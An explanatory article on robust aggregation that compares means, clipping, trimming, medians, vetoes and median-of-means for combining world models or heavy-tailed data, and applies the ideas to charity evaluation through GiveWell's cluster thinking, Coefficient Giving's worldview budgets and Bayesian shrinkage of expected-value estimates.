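# Limiting the Influence of Any Single Hypothesis When Combining World Models

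## The problem and the rules for limiting one model's influence

A person who is unsure how the world works can consult several models of it and combine their answers. The models may be computer simulations, expert forecasts, moral theories, data sources or automated graders. Each model is called a *component*, and the function that combines the components' verdicts into one value or decision is called an *aggregation rule*. With the most familiar rule, the average, one component with an extreme enough verdict can determine the result regardless of the other components' verdicts.

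Statisticians have worked on this weakness since the nineteenth century, when astronomers argued over what to do with a reading that was far from the others. Most of the remedies use a *cap*, a feature of the aggregation rule that bounds how far any single component can move the result. Caps differ in what they limit, and a cap that protects against one kind of mistake usually makes another more likely.

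### Why an average has no limit

Suppose there are *n* components. The decision-maker gives component *i* a credence $p_i$, the probability that this component is the correct one, and the credences add up to one. Let $v_i$ be the value of some action according to component *i*. The credence-weighted average is

$$V = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n .$$

If exactly one component is correct, and each $v_i$ is the action's value when component $i$ is the correct one, then *V* is the action's expected value. If doing nothing has a value of zero, the usual advice is to act when *V* is positive.

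Component *i* contributes $p_i v_i$ to the sum, where $p_i$ is its credence and $v_i$ is the value it assigns to the action. The credence cannot exceed one, but the value is unbounded, so the product is too. Suppose five world models each have a credence of one fifth and assign an action the values −2, −1, −1, −3 and +1000. Four of the five values are slightly negative, but the average is 198.6, so the decision-maker takes the action.

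Capping a model's weight does not by itself limit its effect on the average when values are unbounded. With the fifth model's credence at 1 percent and the rest shared equally among the other four, the average is still about 8.3. It turns negative only when the credence falls below roughly 0.17 percent. At 0.1 percent the average is −0.75, but if the fifth value were 10,000 instead of 1000, the average would be back above 8. (Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a very improbable hypothesis decide because its claimed stakes are large enough.) Adding more models reduces the fifth model's effect but does not bound it. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about averaged scores from panels of language models: the possible error has no bound, however large the panel.

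Averaging can still give the right answer. If the fifth model has a one-in-five chance of being correct, and the action is worth 1000 in that case, acting is an excellent bet. The usual reason for a cap is doubt about these inputs. The one-in-five probability may be far too high, or the figure of 1000 may have come from a mistake.

### Caps on value, on rank and on the decision

*Clipping* replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. With limits of −10 and 10, the fifth value becomes 10 and the average falls from 198.6 to 0.6, which is still positive, so the decision-maker still acts. The other four values add up to −7, so the fifth model can still determine the decision if the limit is above 7, but not if it is below 7. The five numbers don't determine which limit to choose. The astronomer Bessel had a similar concern about arbitrary choices. Anscombe (1960) reports in *Rejection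 of Outliers* that Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely for lying far from the rest, because only equal treatment of all completed observations kept arbitrariness out of the results.

Other rules look at a value's rank. A *trimmed mean* is the average of what remains after one drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. Dropping one value at each end removes −3 and +1000 and leaves an average of −1.33. The *median*, the middle value in order of size, takes trimming as far as it can go, and here it is −1. Both are negative, so the decision-maker does not act. Neither would change if the fifth value were a million. (The median-of-means, a hybrid, averages the data in blocks and takes the median of those averages.)

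The statistician John Tukey preferred softening extreme values to dropping them. He proposed replacing each trimmed value with its nearest surviving neighbour, and named the procedure Winsorizing after a colleague, Charlie Winsor (Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*). In the example, the values become −2, −2, −1, −1 and −1, and their average is −1.4. This amounts to clipping with limits taken from the data, so nobody has to guess the plausible range beforehand.

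Trimming drops a fixed share of the values, whether or not they look suspicious. A rejection rule drops a value only if it lies too far from the others, but it needs some care. Suppose the rule discards everything more than 100 away from the average. The average is 198.6, and all five values are more than 100 away from it, so the rule discards them all. Anscombe noticed this problem and suggested removing only the most distant value, recomputing the average and testing again. Here, that procedure removes +1000, gives a new average of −1.75 and stops.

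A *veto* applies directly to the decision and lets one component block an action but not cause one. The simplest version is to act only if the lowest value is above zero. In the example, the lowest value is −3, so the decision-maker does not act, and the fifth model's +1000 has no effect.

### When the lone model gives a warning

A second version of the example reverses every sign, so the action's value is +2, +1, +1 and +3 under four models and −1000 under the fifth. The table gives the result of each rule in both versions. Its last column shows how far the fifth model could move the result in the original version with the other four values held fixed.

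| Rule | Lone value +1000 | Lone value −1000 | Results the fifth model alone can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 198.6 | −198.6 | any number |
| Mean after clipping to [−10, 10] | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.4 to 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | −1.33 | 1.33 | −2 to −1.33 |
| Median | −1 | 1 | −2 to −1 |
| Minimum | −3 | −1000 | −3 or anything lower |

In the reversed version, the median and the trimmed mean are positive, so the decision-maker goes ahead and the warning of disaster has no effect. The rules discard this warning in the same way they discard an implausible promise, because they use only the numbers and can't distinguish a mistaken outlier from the only model that is right. The central tradeoff in every cap is that limiting the harm from an extreme component that is wrong also means losing the benefit of one that is right.

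The minimum avoids the symmetry because it blocks the action in both versions. Choosing it means judging that a missed warning is worse than a missed opportunity. That judgement is often reasonable, but the minimum blocks sound actions more often as the set of models grows. If each of twenty models has an independent 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a sound action, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will block it.

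Anscombe compared a rejection rule to a householder's fire insurance. The premium is the accuracy lost by using the rule when every observation is sound, and the protection is the error avoided when some are not. It would also help to know how often observations are unsound, but that is hard to establish without a great many of them. The comparison applies to caps in general, although the losses are not always spread out. A chemist who applies a rule to thousands of routine measurements loses a little accuracy at a time, while someone making a single large decision may take the whole loss at once by turning down the one offer of +1000 that was real.

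### Contamination and the breakdown point

To compare caps one needs a description of what can go wrong. Tukey supplied one in a 1960 paper on sampling from "contaminated" distributions, and Peter Huber built a general theory on it in 1964. As Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, sets it out, the contamination model is

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,G + \varepsilon H ,$$

where *G* is the distribution of sound values, *H* is some other distribution about which one may know nothing, and ε is a small share. Each value is sound with probability 1 − ε and could be anything with probability ε. For a set of world models, *contamination* means that a minority of the components may have arbitrary values, by error or by design.

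The assumption is realistic. Hampel collected reports of gross errors in engineering, industrial, medical and seismological data and concluded that having 5 to 10 percent wrong values in a data set was closer to the rule than the exception. Errors far less obvious than +1000 can also do damage. In Tukey's calculations, when a tenth of the values came from a distribution with the same centre but three times the spread, the efficiency of the mean fell to about 70 percent, so it needed about ten observations to match the precision of the best available method with seven. A mean with 6 percent trimmed from each end stayed above roughly 95 percent efficiency for any share of values from the wider distribution between zero and a tenth. Trimming therefore gave considerable protection for a small loss of efficiency, though these figures concern many measurements of one quantity, which is an easier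 setting than combining five rival accounts of the world.

A simpler measure is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupted components that can push the combined result arbitrarily far. Hampel (1971) defined it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, and David Donoho and Huber later popularized a version for finite samples. With five models, it takes one corrupted model to break the mean, two to break the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, and three to break the median. As the number of models grows, the breakdown point approaches zero for the mean, the share trimmed from each end for the trimmed mean, and one half for the median.

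One half is a natural upper limit on the fraction of corrupted values a rule can tolerate. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives a sample of six values in which three lie near 1.5 and the other three are copies of them shifted upward by a huge amount. Nothing in the sample shows which three are the originals. If adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to a rule's result, that rule must fail on such a sample.

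Clipping to a fixed range avoids the ceiling because its result can never leave the range. Its breakdown point is 1, but in the five-model example a single value was still enough to change the decision. The breakdown point measures how far corrupted components can drag a result, not whether the result crosses zero. Davies and Gather therefore hold that breakdown points allow useful comparisons only among rules whose results shift with the data. The result of a fixed clip doesn't shift this way. If we add 100 to all five values in the example, each clips to 10 and the differences between the models disappear. Such a clip suits a decision-maker who knows in advance where reasonable values lie.

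A high breakdown point is also not a goal in itself. Huber, who helped popularize the measure, thought it just as foolish to uncritically insist on a breakdown point near 50 percent as to uncritically use a method with one below 5 percent.

### Where extreme values come from

Whether a cap does more good than harm depends a good deal on how the extreme value arose. It may have arisen by chance, since some quantities do take rare and enormous values. Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, advises keeping an outlier that merely reflects the natural variability of the data. Suppose the five numbers were the payoffs from five trials of one gamble instead of the values from five theories. The +1000 would be the reason to play, and trimming it would remove what one wanted to measure. Anscombe made the same point about farm and factory output, where the mean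 yield matters and the median is no substitute, and Hampel made it about incomes. Liu and Roberts (2026), in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, warn that replacing a mean with a median can change the objective of an optimization method.

An extreme value may also be a mistake, such as a copying error or a measurement of the wrong thing. Finding and correcting the mistake then works better than any cap. If the fifth model's output was 1.000 and someone lost the decimal point, restoring it brings the plain average to −1.2 and solves the problem. Grubbs recommends looking for a physical cause first and, if none is found, at least reporting the discordant value and how far the analysis relied on it. This is harder with rival theories, because the extreme value may come from an assumption that one side considers a blunder and the other considers an insight.

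Manipulation is different again, because someone who knows the aggregation rule chooses the value to suit it. Anscombe's analysis assumed that spurious readings occur independently of one another and of what the correct readings would have been. A manipulator can violate both assumptions by corrupting several components together and fitting the false values to the true ones. Suppose the manipulator wants the action in the original example to go ahead and controls only the fifth model. Any value above 7 works under the plain average or under clipping to [−10, 10]. No value works under the trimmed mean or the median, because the other four models are all negative. But if those four stood at −1, −1, +1 and +1, the median would equal whatever the manipulator reported between −1 and +1, so +0.5 would be enough. The cap still limits how far one component can move the result, but in a close case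 a small shift can change the decision.

All these rules also depend on sound components outnumbering corrupted ones. A cap can't catch a *shared error*, a mistake that most or all components make, because the erroneous values don't stand out from the rest. If the four models near −2 all rely on the same faulty data and the fifth does not, the median will reflect the faulty data.

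## Averaging data in which rare values are huge

A sample average can be far from the true average even when every value in the sample, however extreme, is genuine. Most claims on an insurance policy, for example, are small and a few are enormous, so a sample used to estimate the average claim may contain too many of the enormous ones or none at all. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, and they have worked out fairly exactly how much a cap helps with them.

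In the standard problem, a statistician estimates the mean μ of a distribution from *n* independent draws. The statistician doesn't know the standard deviation σ and assumes only that the variance, σ², is finite. They pick a failure probability δ, say 0.001, and want a margin of error that the estimate's distance from μ exceeds with probability at most δ.

### What the plain average guarantees

The average of *n* draws has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with finite variance, limits the probability of landing more than *t* standard deviations from the mean to 1/*t*². Setting 1/*t*² equal to δ gives a margin of

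$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}} .$$

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that this is essentially the best margin one can guarantee for the average. For example, with σ = 1, 1,000 draws and δ = 0.001, the margin is exactly 1. Suppose each draw is 0, except that one time in a million it is +1000 or −1000 with equal chance. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The chance that a sample of 1,000 contains one of these huge values is almost exactly one in a thousand, and a single one moves the average by 1.

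If the draws came from a normal distribution, the margin at the same confidence would be about 0.10. The gap widens as δ shrinks, because the normal margin grows only like √ln(1/δ) while Chebyshev's grows like 1/√δ. At a failure probability of one in a million, the normal margin is about 0.15 and Chebyshev's is 31.6.

### Median-of-means and its proof

Median-of-means comes close to the normal margin's dependence on δ for every distribution with finite variance. Several groups proposed it independently from the 1980s onwards. The procedure is short:

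1. Set the number of blocks *k* to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up.
2. Split the draws into *k* blocks of *m* = *n*/*k* draws each, without regard to their values.
3. Average each block.
4. Return the median of the *k* averages.

For δ = 0.001, this means 56 blocks. In the example above, a single huge value inflates the average of one block and leaves the other 55 averages at zero, so the median is zero.

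The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality again, but asks much less of it. A block average has a standard deviation of σ/√m, so it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. Call such a block bad. The median can miss by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half the blocks are bad. One expects at most a quarter of them to be bad, and because the blocks are independent, an excess of that size is very unlikely when there are many blocks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, puts its probability at no more than $e^{-k/8}$. With *k* = 8 log(1/δ) that probability is δ, and the margin becomes

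$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Each block's average needs to be accurate only three times in four. The high confidence comes from the number of blocks, so the margin depends on δ through a logarithm. With σ = 1 and 1,000 draws, the margin at δ = 0.001 is about 0.47, compared with 1 for the plain average. The plain average would need roughly four and a half times as many draws to match it. At δ = 0.000001, the margin is 0.67, compared with 31.6 for the plain average.

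### The trimmed mean and the size of the constants

The trimmed mean has a guarantee of the same order. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved that if one drops log(4/δ) draws from each end, rounded up, and averages the rest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

$$\left(3\sqrt2+8+(4+4\sqrt2)\,x\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad x=\sqrt{2\log(4/\delta)},$$

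provided *n* is large enough (about 109 for δ = 0.001). At that confidence the rule drops nine draws from each end, whether the sample has a thousand draws or a million. The survey by Lugosi and Mendelson analyses a variant that sets its limits from one half of the sample, clips the other half to those limits and averages it. For *n* draws in total, its margin is 9σ√(2 log(8/δ)/n).

The table gives the margins as multiples of σ/√n.

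| Rule | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (Chebyshev) | 4.5 | 31.6 | 1000 |
| Median-of-means | 9.8 | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| Clipping with limits from half the sample | 28.7 | 38.2 | 50.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.8 | 51.6 | 65.5 |
| Best possible, for large samples | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

At 95 percent confidence, the plain average has a better guarantee than any of the three caps. Median-of-means has a better guarantee than the average only when δ is below about 0.006, and the two trimming rules still have worse ones at 0.001. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Much of the size of the trimmed mean's constants comes from the method of proof. Oliveira and colleagues prove a margin for it that is close to the best possible when the sample is large and the distribution meets a condition slightly stronger than finite variance. Still,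 these theorems don't justify abandoning the average when 95 percent confidence is enough.

δ usually has to be very small when many estimates must all be right. Liu and Roberts, for example, study optimization methods that fit a local model to many noisy function values at once. For a hundred independent estimates to have a 95 percent chance of all being accurate, each one can fail only about once in two thousand times. The number of draws required is proportional to 1/δ under Chebyshev's inequality, but to log(1/δ) under the capped rules.

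Later work closed most of the gap to the last row of the table. In *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, Lee and Valiant (2020) start from a median-of-means estimate, then discard a fraction of each draw proportional to its squared distance from that estimate, up to the whole draw. They choose the proportion so that the fractions add up to ⅓ log(1/δ), which is 2.3 draws at δ = 0.001. Without knowing σ, their rule reaches a margin of σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), up to a factor that approaches one as δ and log(1/δ)/n shrink. For known σ, van Parys and Zwart (2026) give an exact finite-sample result in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*. A suitable rule keeps the probability of erring by more than Δ in a given direction below (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2), and no rule can achieve a faster exponential rate. For 1,000 draws with σ = 1, this gives a margin of about 0.12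 at δ = 0.001. The two simple caps have larger constants but don't require knowing σ.

Median-of-means also loses precision when the data are well behaved. With many draws, a finite third moment and a number of blocks that grows slowly enough, its variance is π/2 times that of the plain average, so it needs about 57 percent more data for the same precision. Dang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, prove that it is close to optimal in a strong theoretical sense but note that its large variance makes it a poor choice in practice.

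### A lottery that pays one time in a hundred

All these margins are multiples of σ, and σ can be much larger than the mean. For example, a lottery ticket that pays 1000 with probability 1 percent and otherwise nothing has a mean of 10, a median of 0 and a standard deviation of about 99.5.

Suppose someone applies median-of-means to the results of 10,000 tickets. With 1,000 blocks of 10, about 90 percent of the blocks contain no win, so the median block average is 0. If the same results are split into 100 blocks of 100, about 37 percent of the blocks contain no win, another 37 percent contain exactly one and the rest contain more. The median block then has one win and an average of 10.

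The rule switches once a block is more likely than not to contain a win, which for this lottery happens at 69 tickets. The exact agreement at 100 is partly luck, because the median block holds a whole number of wins. The typical estimate is 12.5 with many blocks of 80 tickets and 6.7 with many blocks of 150. These swings shrink as the blocks grow.

The required confidence fixes the number of blocks, so it can change the estimate. With 2,400 tickets, 95 percent confidence calls for 24 blocks of 100, and the estimate is usually 10. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent calls for 56 blocks of about 43, and the estimate is usually 0. Both results are consistent with the theorem, whose margin at 99.9 percent is about 30 here. The statistician has to choose δ first. The survey by Lugosi and Mendelson includes a proof that, without further assumptions, no single rule achieves margins of this kind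 at widely different confidence levels.

The effect of trimming depends on whether one drops a fixed number of draws or a fixed share. Dropping nine from each end of 1,000 tickets typically removes nine of ten wins and leaves an estimate of about 1. With 10,000 tickets, the same rule removes nine of about 100 wins and gives about 9.1, and the estimate approaches 10 as the number of tickets grows. Dropping 10 percent from each end gives 0 however many tickets there are, because only about 1 percent of tickets win, so this rule estimates a different quantity from the mean.

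For someone who can buy many tickets at a price of 5, the estimate of 0 is an expensive error. The plain average of 2,400 results is 10, with a standard error of about 2, which supports buying. But a buyer who can afford only one ticket and mainly wants to know what will probably happen learns more from the median.

The median is the better choice if the same numbers come from a computer simulation whose correct output is 0 but which fails 1 percent of the time and then returns 1000. Liu and Roberts analyse failures of this kind and show that when most runs succeed and return the exact value, the median recovers that value with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast. The mean and median-of-means both estimate the average over good and failed runs together, and median-of-means with blocks of 100 gives 10 only because of the failures.

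With few draws, no rule can recover the value of the lottery. Fifty tickets contain no win about 60 percent of the time, and such a sample looks exactly like one from a worthless lottery. The proof that the order √(log(1/δ)/n) is unavoidable uses this fact by comparing a distribution with a rare gain to one with an equally rare loss. When the rare outcome doesn't appear, both give only zeros, so any rule must return the same estimate for two different means. Dang and colleagues generalize the argument to any distribution with a finite mean. They construct a second distribution whose mean is rather different, even though it makes no outcome more than twice as likely, and show that no test can reliably distinguish the two from *n* draws.

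### When some of the data are corrupt

So far every draw has been sound. Now let a share ε of them be arbitrary, perhaps because someone has inspected the sample and altered it. The best achievable error becomes, up to a constant,

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as the sample grows. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that a version of the trimmed mean attains this order and that no rule can improve on it when all we know is that the variance is finite.

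The lottery shows where the first term comes from. Suppose someone can alter slightly more than 1 percent of a very large sample of results and changes every 1000 to 0. The sample is now all zeros, as it would be for a worthless lottery. The true mean could be 0 or 10, and any estimate misses one of them by at least 5. A larger sample does not help, because the number of results the person can alter grows with it. In general, values with a total probability of ε can lie as far as σ/√ε from the mean without pushing the variance above σ². They can therefore contribute up to ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean, and someone who can alter the data can erase or imitate that contribution. For the lottery with ε at 1 percent, σ√ε is 9.95, almost all of the ticket's expected value.

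Median-of-means is subject to this limit because corrupted draws restrict its block size. One corrupted draw can ruin a block, so there must be more than twice as many blocks as corrupted draws. If 1 percent of the draws are corrupt, each block must hold fewer than 50 draws, and adding data produces more blocks without making their averages more precise. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that the rule is still of optimal order for distributions with finite variance. More data stops helping much at around log(2/δ)/ε draws, or about 760 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

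In the lottery, median-of-means returns 0 unless each block has at least 69 tickets, so using blocks of fewer than 50 to protect against 1 percent corruption removes the whole value of a genuine 1 percent prize from the estimate. The version of trimming that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse also removes it, because it clips more than 8 percent of the sample at each end to guard against 1 percent corruption.

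Stronger assumptions about the uncorrupted data reduce the unavoidable error. For normally distributed data, it is of order σε instead of σ√ε, which is ten times smaller at 1 percent corruption, ignoring constants. A value far from the rest is then much more likely to be corrupt, so discarding it adds little error. A rule's breakdown point does not reflect this difference in error.

*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) shows that any rule that withstands adversarial corruption and uses no randomness of its own also succeeds with high probability on heavy-tailed data. In the lottery example, however, a statistician who guards against corruption that never occurs may throw away a real prize.

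### Hypotheses are not draws

The proof for median-of-means assumes that the draws all come from a distribution whose mean is the quantity of interest, so each block average is probably close to it. It also assumes that the draws are independent, so half the blocks are unlikely to be far off together. Sometimes a researcher can make both assumptions true by design. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate how removing each piece of a prompt would change a language model's output. They break the calculation into terms and estimate the harder ones with random vectors they generate themselves. Each vector gives an independent estimate whose expected value is the term they want, so the theorem for the trimmed mean applies directly.

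World models, such as climate models or moral theories, are not draws from a population whose mean is the truth, and there may be no such population. They also share errors, so they are not independent. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.3, the average of even an unlimited number of models has 30 percent of the error variance of a single model.

There are also usually too few models. Even if five models were independent draws around the truth, the block argument, with one model per block and an exact count in place of Hoeffding's bound, would guarantee only that their median lies within two standard deviations of the truth about 90 percent of the time. At the same confidence, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee that their plain average lies within about 1.4 standard deviations.

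Median-of-means can still make the credence in each model more reliable. Minsker and Yao (2022) point out in *Median of Means Principle for Bayesian Inference* that under ordinary Bayesian updating, one corrupted observation can concentrate belief arbitrarily far from the truth. They divide the observations into blocks, compute how well each hypothesis fits each block, and combine the results with a smoothed version of the median. This limits how much any one observation can influence the credences, but it doesn't limit the value a hypothesis assigns to an action, so it does not prevent fanaticism.

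A 1 percent credence in a model that predicts a payoff of 1000 has an expected value of 10, the same as the lottery ticket. Someone who doubts the lottery's 1 percent can examine more tickets, and someone who buys many tickets will collect close to 10 per ticket on average. But adding more models does not test the 1 percent credence in the same way, and a decision-maker whose action depends on that model being correct cannot spread the bet over many independent worlds.

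## Comparing charities when one estimate is enormous

A charity evaluator often has to compare an estimate based on good data with a far larger one based on guesswork. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, faced this problem when it began to compare malaria nets with research on climate risks and campaigns against factory farming. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) why he does not automatically choose the option with the largest estimate.

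### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky uses "sequence thinking" to mean building one model of a decision, putting a best guess on each question in it and accepting the result. "Cluster thinking" means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which choice each one supports and weighing those conclusions against each other. A perspective can be as crude as the observation that similar plans have gone badly.

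His example is a choice between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does basic research to improve the odds of eventual space colonization. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each charity saves per dollar. They halve Charity A's figure in case the evidence is too optimistic and halve it again to account for doubts about the organization. For Charity B, they multiply the change in the odds of colonization by the number of lives colonization would be worth. They then cut the result four times in succession: by 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, by 75 percent to account for doubts about the organization, by 80 percent because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and by another 95 percent because charities like A have a better track record.

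Together, the cuts leave Charity B with 1/8,000 of its original estimate and Charity A with a quarter of its own, so B's estimate shrinks by a factor of 2,000 relative to A's. B still wins if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times A's. A calculation that counts all the people who might live in space can easily exceed that ratio.

A cluster thinker starts from the same considerations. The calculation for Charity A is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts strongly in A's favour, while the calculation for Charity B counts only weakly in B's favour because so much of it is guesswork. Expert opinion, the quality of the organization and the track record all favour A, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident in them. The cluster thinker therefore chooses Charity A without having to decide how likely space colonization is or what it would be worth.

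Karnofsky describes the uncertain perspective as "sandboxed". Its weight depends on its *robustness*, roughly the chance that its conclusion would survive more information and better thinking, and not on the size of the effect it claims. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. This resembles clipping, except that the limit rises with trust in the source. If an expected-value calculation is robust enough, it determines the decision under either style of thinking.

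### Arguments about sandboxing

The main argument for sandboxing is that one error can badly distort the result of a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. Multiplying ten such probabilities gives between 0.1 and 11 percent. If one of the ten should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky adds that such errors tend to produce overestimates, because forgetting a condition makes a plan look more likely to succeed. Estimating from the track record of similar plans doesn't require listing every condition.

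He also cites successful forecasters, such as Nate Silver, who combine several models and worry when their own forecast is far from everyone else's. In such a system, a component that differs from the others by a factor of 10 billion probably contains a coding error. This is good evidence for caps in election forecasting, but weaker evidence for caps in charity comparisons, where forecasters rarely find out whether they were right. An election forecast also combines probabilities, which can't exceed one, so one model can't dominate the average the way an estimate of lives saved can.

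He also argues that people who know their judgement is impaired are safer with a limit that holds whatever they calculate. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value could try to adjust for being drunk, but would be guessing the adjustment with the same impaired mind.

Karnofsky believes the world needs more sequence thinking more than it needs more cluster thinking. Explicit steps let other people find mistakes, and they can lead to conclusions that conventional opinion would have ruled out. He himself resisted the arguments for giving aid to poor countries over aid within rich ones, and for worrying about global catastrophes, until he learned how thoroughly other people had researched them. He therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice.

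Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that if scientists discovered the universe to be 10²² times larger than anyone thought, a charity that promotes space colonization would keep the same rating, because it already had full marks for importance. He conjectured that cluster thinking improves the typical result but may lower the average, because it fails when the most is at stake. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that examples like the drunk person show that sequence thinking is irrational, not just wrong most of the time. Their disagreement resembles the one about the lottery ticket that pays 1000 one time in a hundred, which has a median payout of 0 and a mean of 10. It depends largely on how often enormous claims about charities are true, and neither had data on that.

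The philosopher Nick Beckstead worried that a cap on importance could let several confident but trivial points, such as those about rudeness or company policy, outweigh an uncertain argument that an action might cause a nuclear meltdown. He also feared that a transparent, well-run opera charity would compare too favorably with an average vaccination charity. Carl Shulman suggested looking at where the enormous ratios come from. Often someone has counted the effects on future generations for one cause but not for another. Making the most ambitious case for every cause brings the estimates closer together, so the cap has less effect.

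### Limits on budgets

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, limits how much money it allocates to any one worldview. Its *Worldview Diversification* defines a worldview as a set of assumptions about what matters morally and how change happens. The four worldviews it currently uses emphasize measurable gains in global health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and moral concern for animals. It divides its resources among them according to how credible it finds each one overall. A worldview does not get a larger share just because its supporters raise their claim of superiority from 10-fold to 100,000-fold.

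Dividing money into separate budgets handles a lone warning better than taking the median does. If one of five models predicts disaster, the median discards its estimate, but a funder with a budget for catastrophic risks pays for some work on that risk and leaves the other budgets intact. This requires money that can be divided, so it doesn't help with a single yes-or-no decision.

Coefficient Giving also sets out the case against its policy. If one worldview is far better than the others, dividing the money wastes much of it. A philanthropist also has less reason than an investor to hedge, because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. The organization's main answer, which it admits is controversial, is that worldviews may be incommensurable, with no common scale for comparing a year of human life with the suffering of a hen. It also says that a funder who works in several areas learns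 more and can change course faster.

Its other argument is that returns diminish, because each worldview has only so many excellent opportunities. This gives even someone who maximizes expected value a reason to spread money, but it can't justify a roughly even split when one cause's estimated importance is enormous. Suppose the return on an extra dollar in each area is inversely proportional to what the area has already received. The best split is then proportional to importance, so a cause that is 100,000 times as important should get 100,000 times as much money. The organization accepts that the argument weakens when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger, so in that case the argument for an even split depends mostly on incommensurability.

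In practice the limits are loose. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 and has historically tried to equalize the good done by an extra dollar within causes and sometimes across them. Doing that across worldviews requires a common scale, which incommensurability rules out. No precise formula sets the shares, and they can change quickly. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. It later raised the figure to $1 billion as a one-off surge, saying it expected more philanthropic funding for such work. If a funder can revise its own limits, they protect it from an extreme argument only while it finds the argument unpersuasive.

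### Modelling the error instead

Perhaps no separate cap is necessary, because ordinary probability theory already discounts unreliable estimates. Karnofsky argued along these lines in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He used the example of a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

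For charities, he starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the value of an action before one sees the estimate. Suppose it is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value as *X*, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *s*. Bayes' rule weights the prior mean and the estimate by the inverse of their variances, so the new expected value is

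$$\frac{X}{1+s^2}.$$

If the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*, then *s* is about equal to *X* and the result is *X*/(1 + *X*²). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 10 to 0.099, and 1000 to 0.001. Above 1, a larger estimate makes the action look worse, which is harsher than sandboxing. For the estimate of 1000, it is also harsher than assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the estimate is worthless, which would still leave a value of 0.1.

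This result depends on the error growing with the estimate. If the error's standard deviation stays at 10 however large the estimate is, the expected value is *X*/101, which grows without limit as *X* grows. Shrinkage limits the influence of a huge estimate only if the error variance rises at least in proportion to the estimate.

The shape of the prior matters too. Under the normal prior, the probability of a true value above 1000 has more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point, so almost any error is a better explanation for an estimate of 1000. A second prior has the same mean and standard deviation but the shape of the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the value is 0 except for one chance in a million of +1000 or −1000. The table shows the result of combining each prior with an estimate of 1000.

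| Standard deviation of the error | Expected value, normal prior | Expected value, prior with rare huge values |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 118 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1000 |

When the estimate is extremely rough, the two priors give similar answers. If the standard error is 200, an action with no value would have to be overestimated by five standard errors to look like 1000. That is so rare that there is about a 12 percent chance the value really is 1000. If the standard error is 100, it is practically certain. The normal prior, however, still gives both estimates almost no weight.

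If the prior has a sufficiently heavy tail, an enormous estimate *X* can dominate the comparison even when its error is as large as *X*. With an error that large, the estimate favours a true value near *X* over one near 0 by a modest factor that doesn't depend on *X*, so the expected value is roughly proportional to *X* times the prior probability of values that large. This product grows without limit as *X* increases if values ten times as large are less than ten times as rare. Such a prior has no finite mean, which causes other problems.

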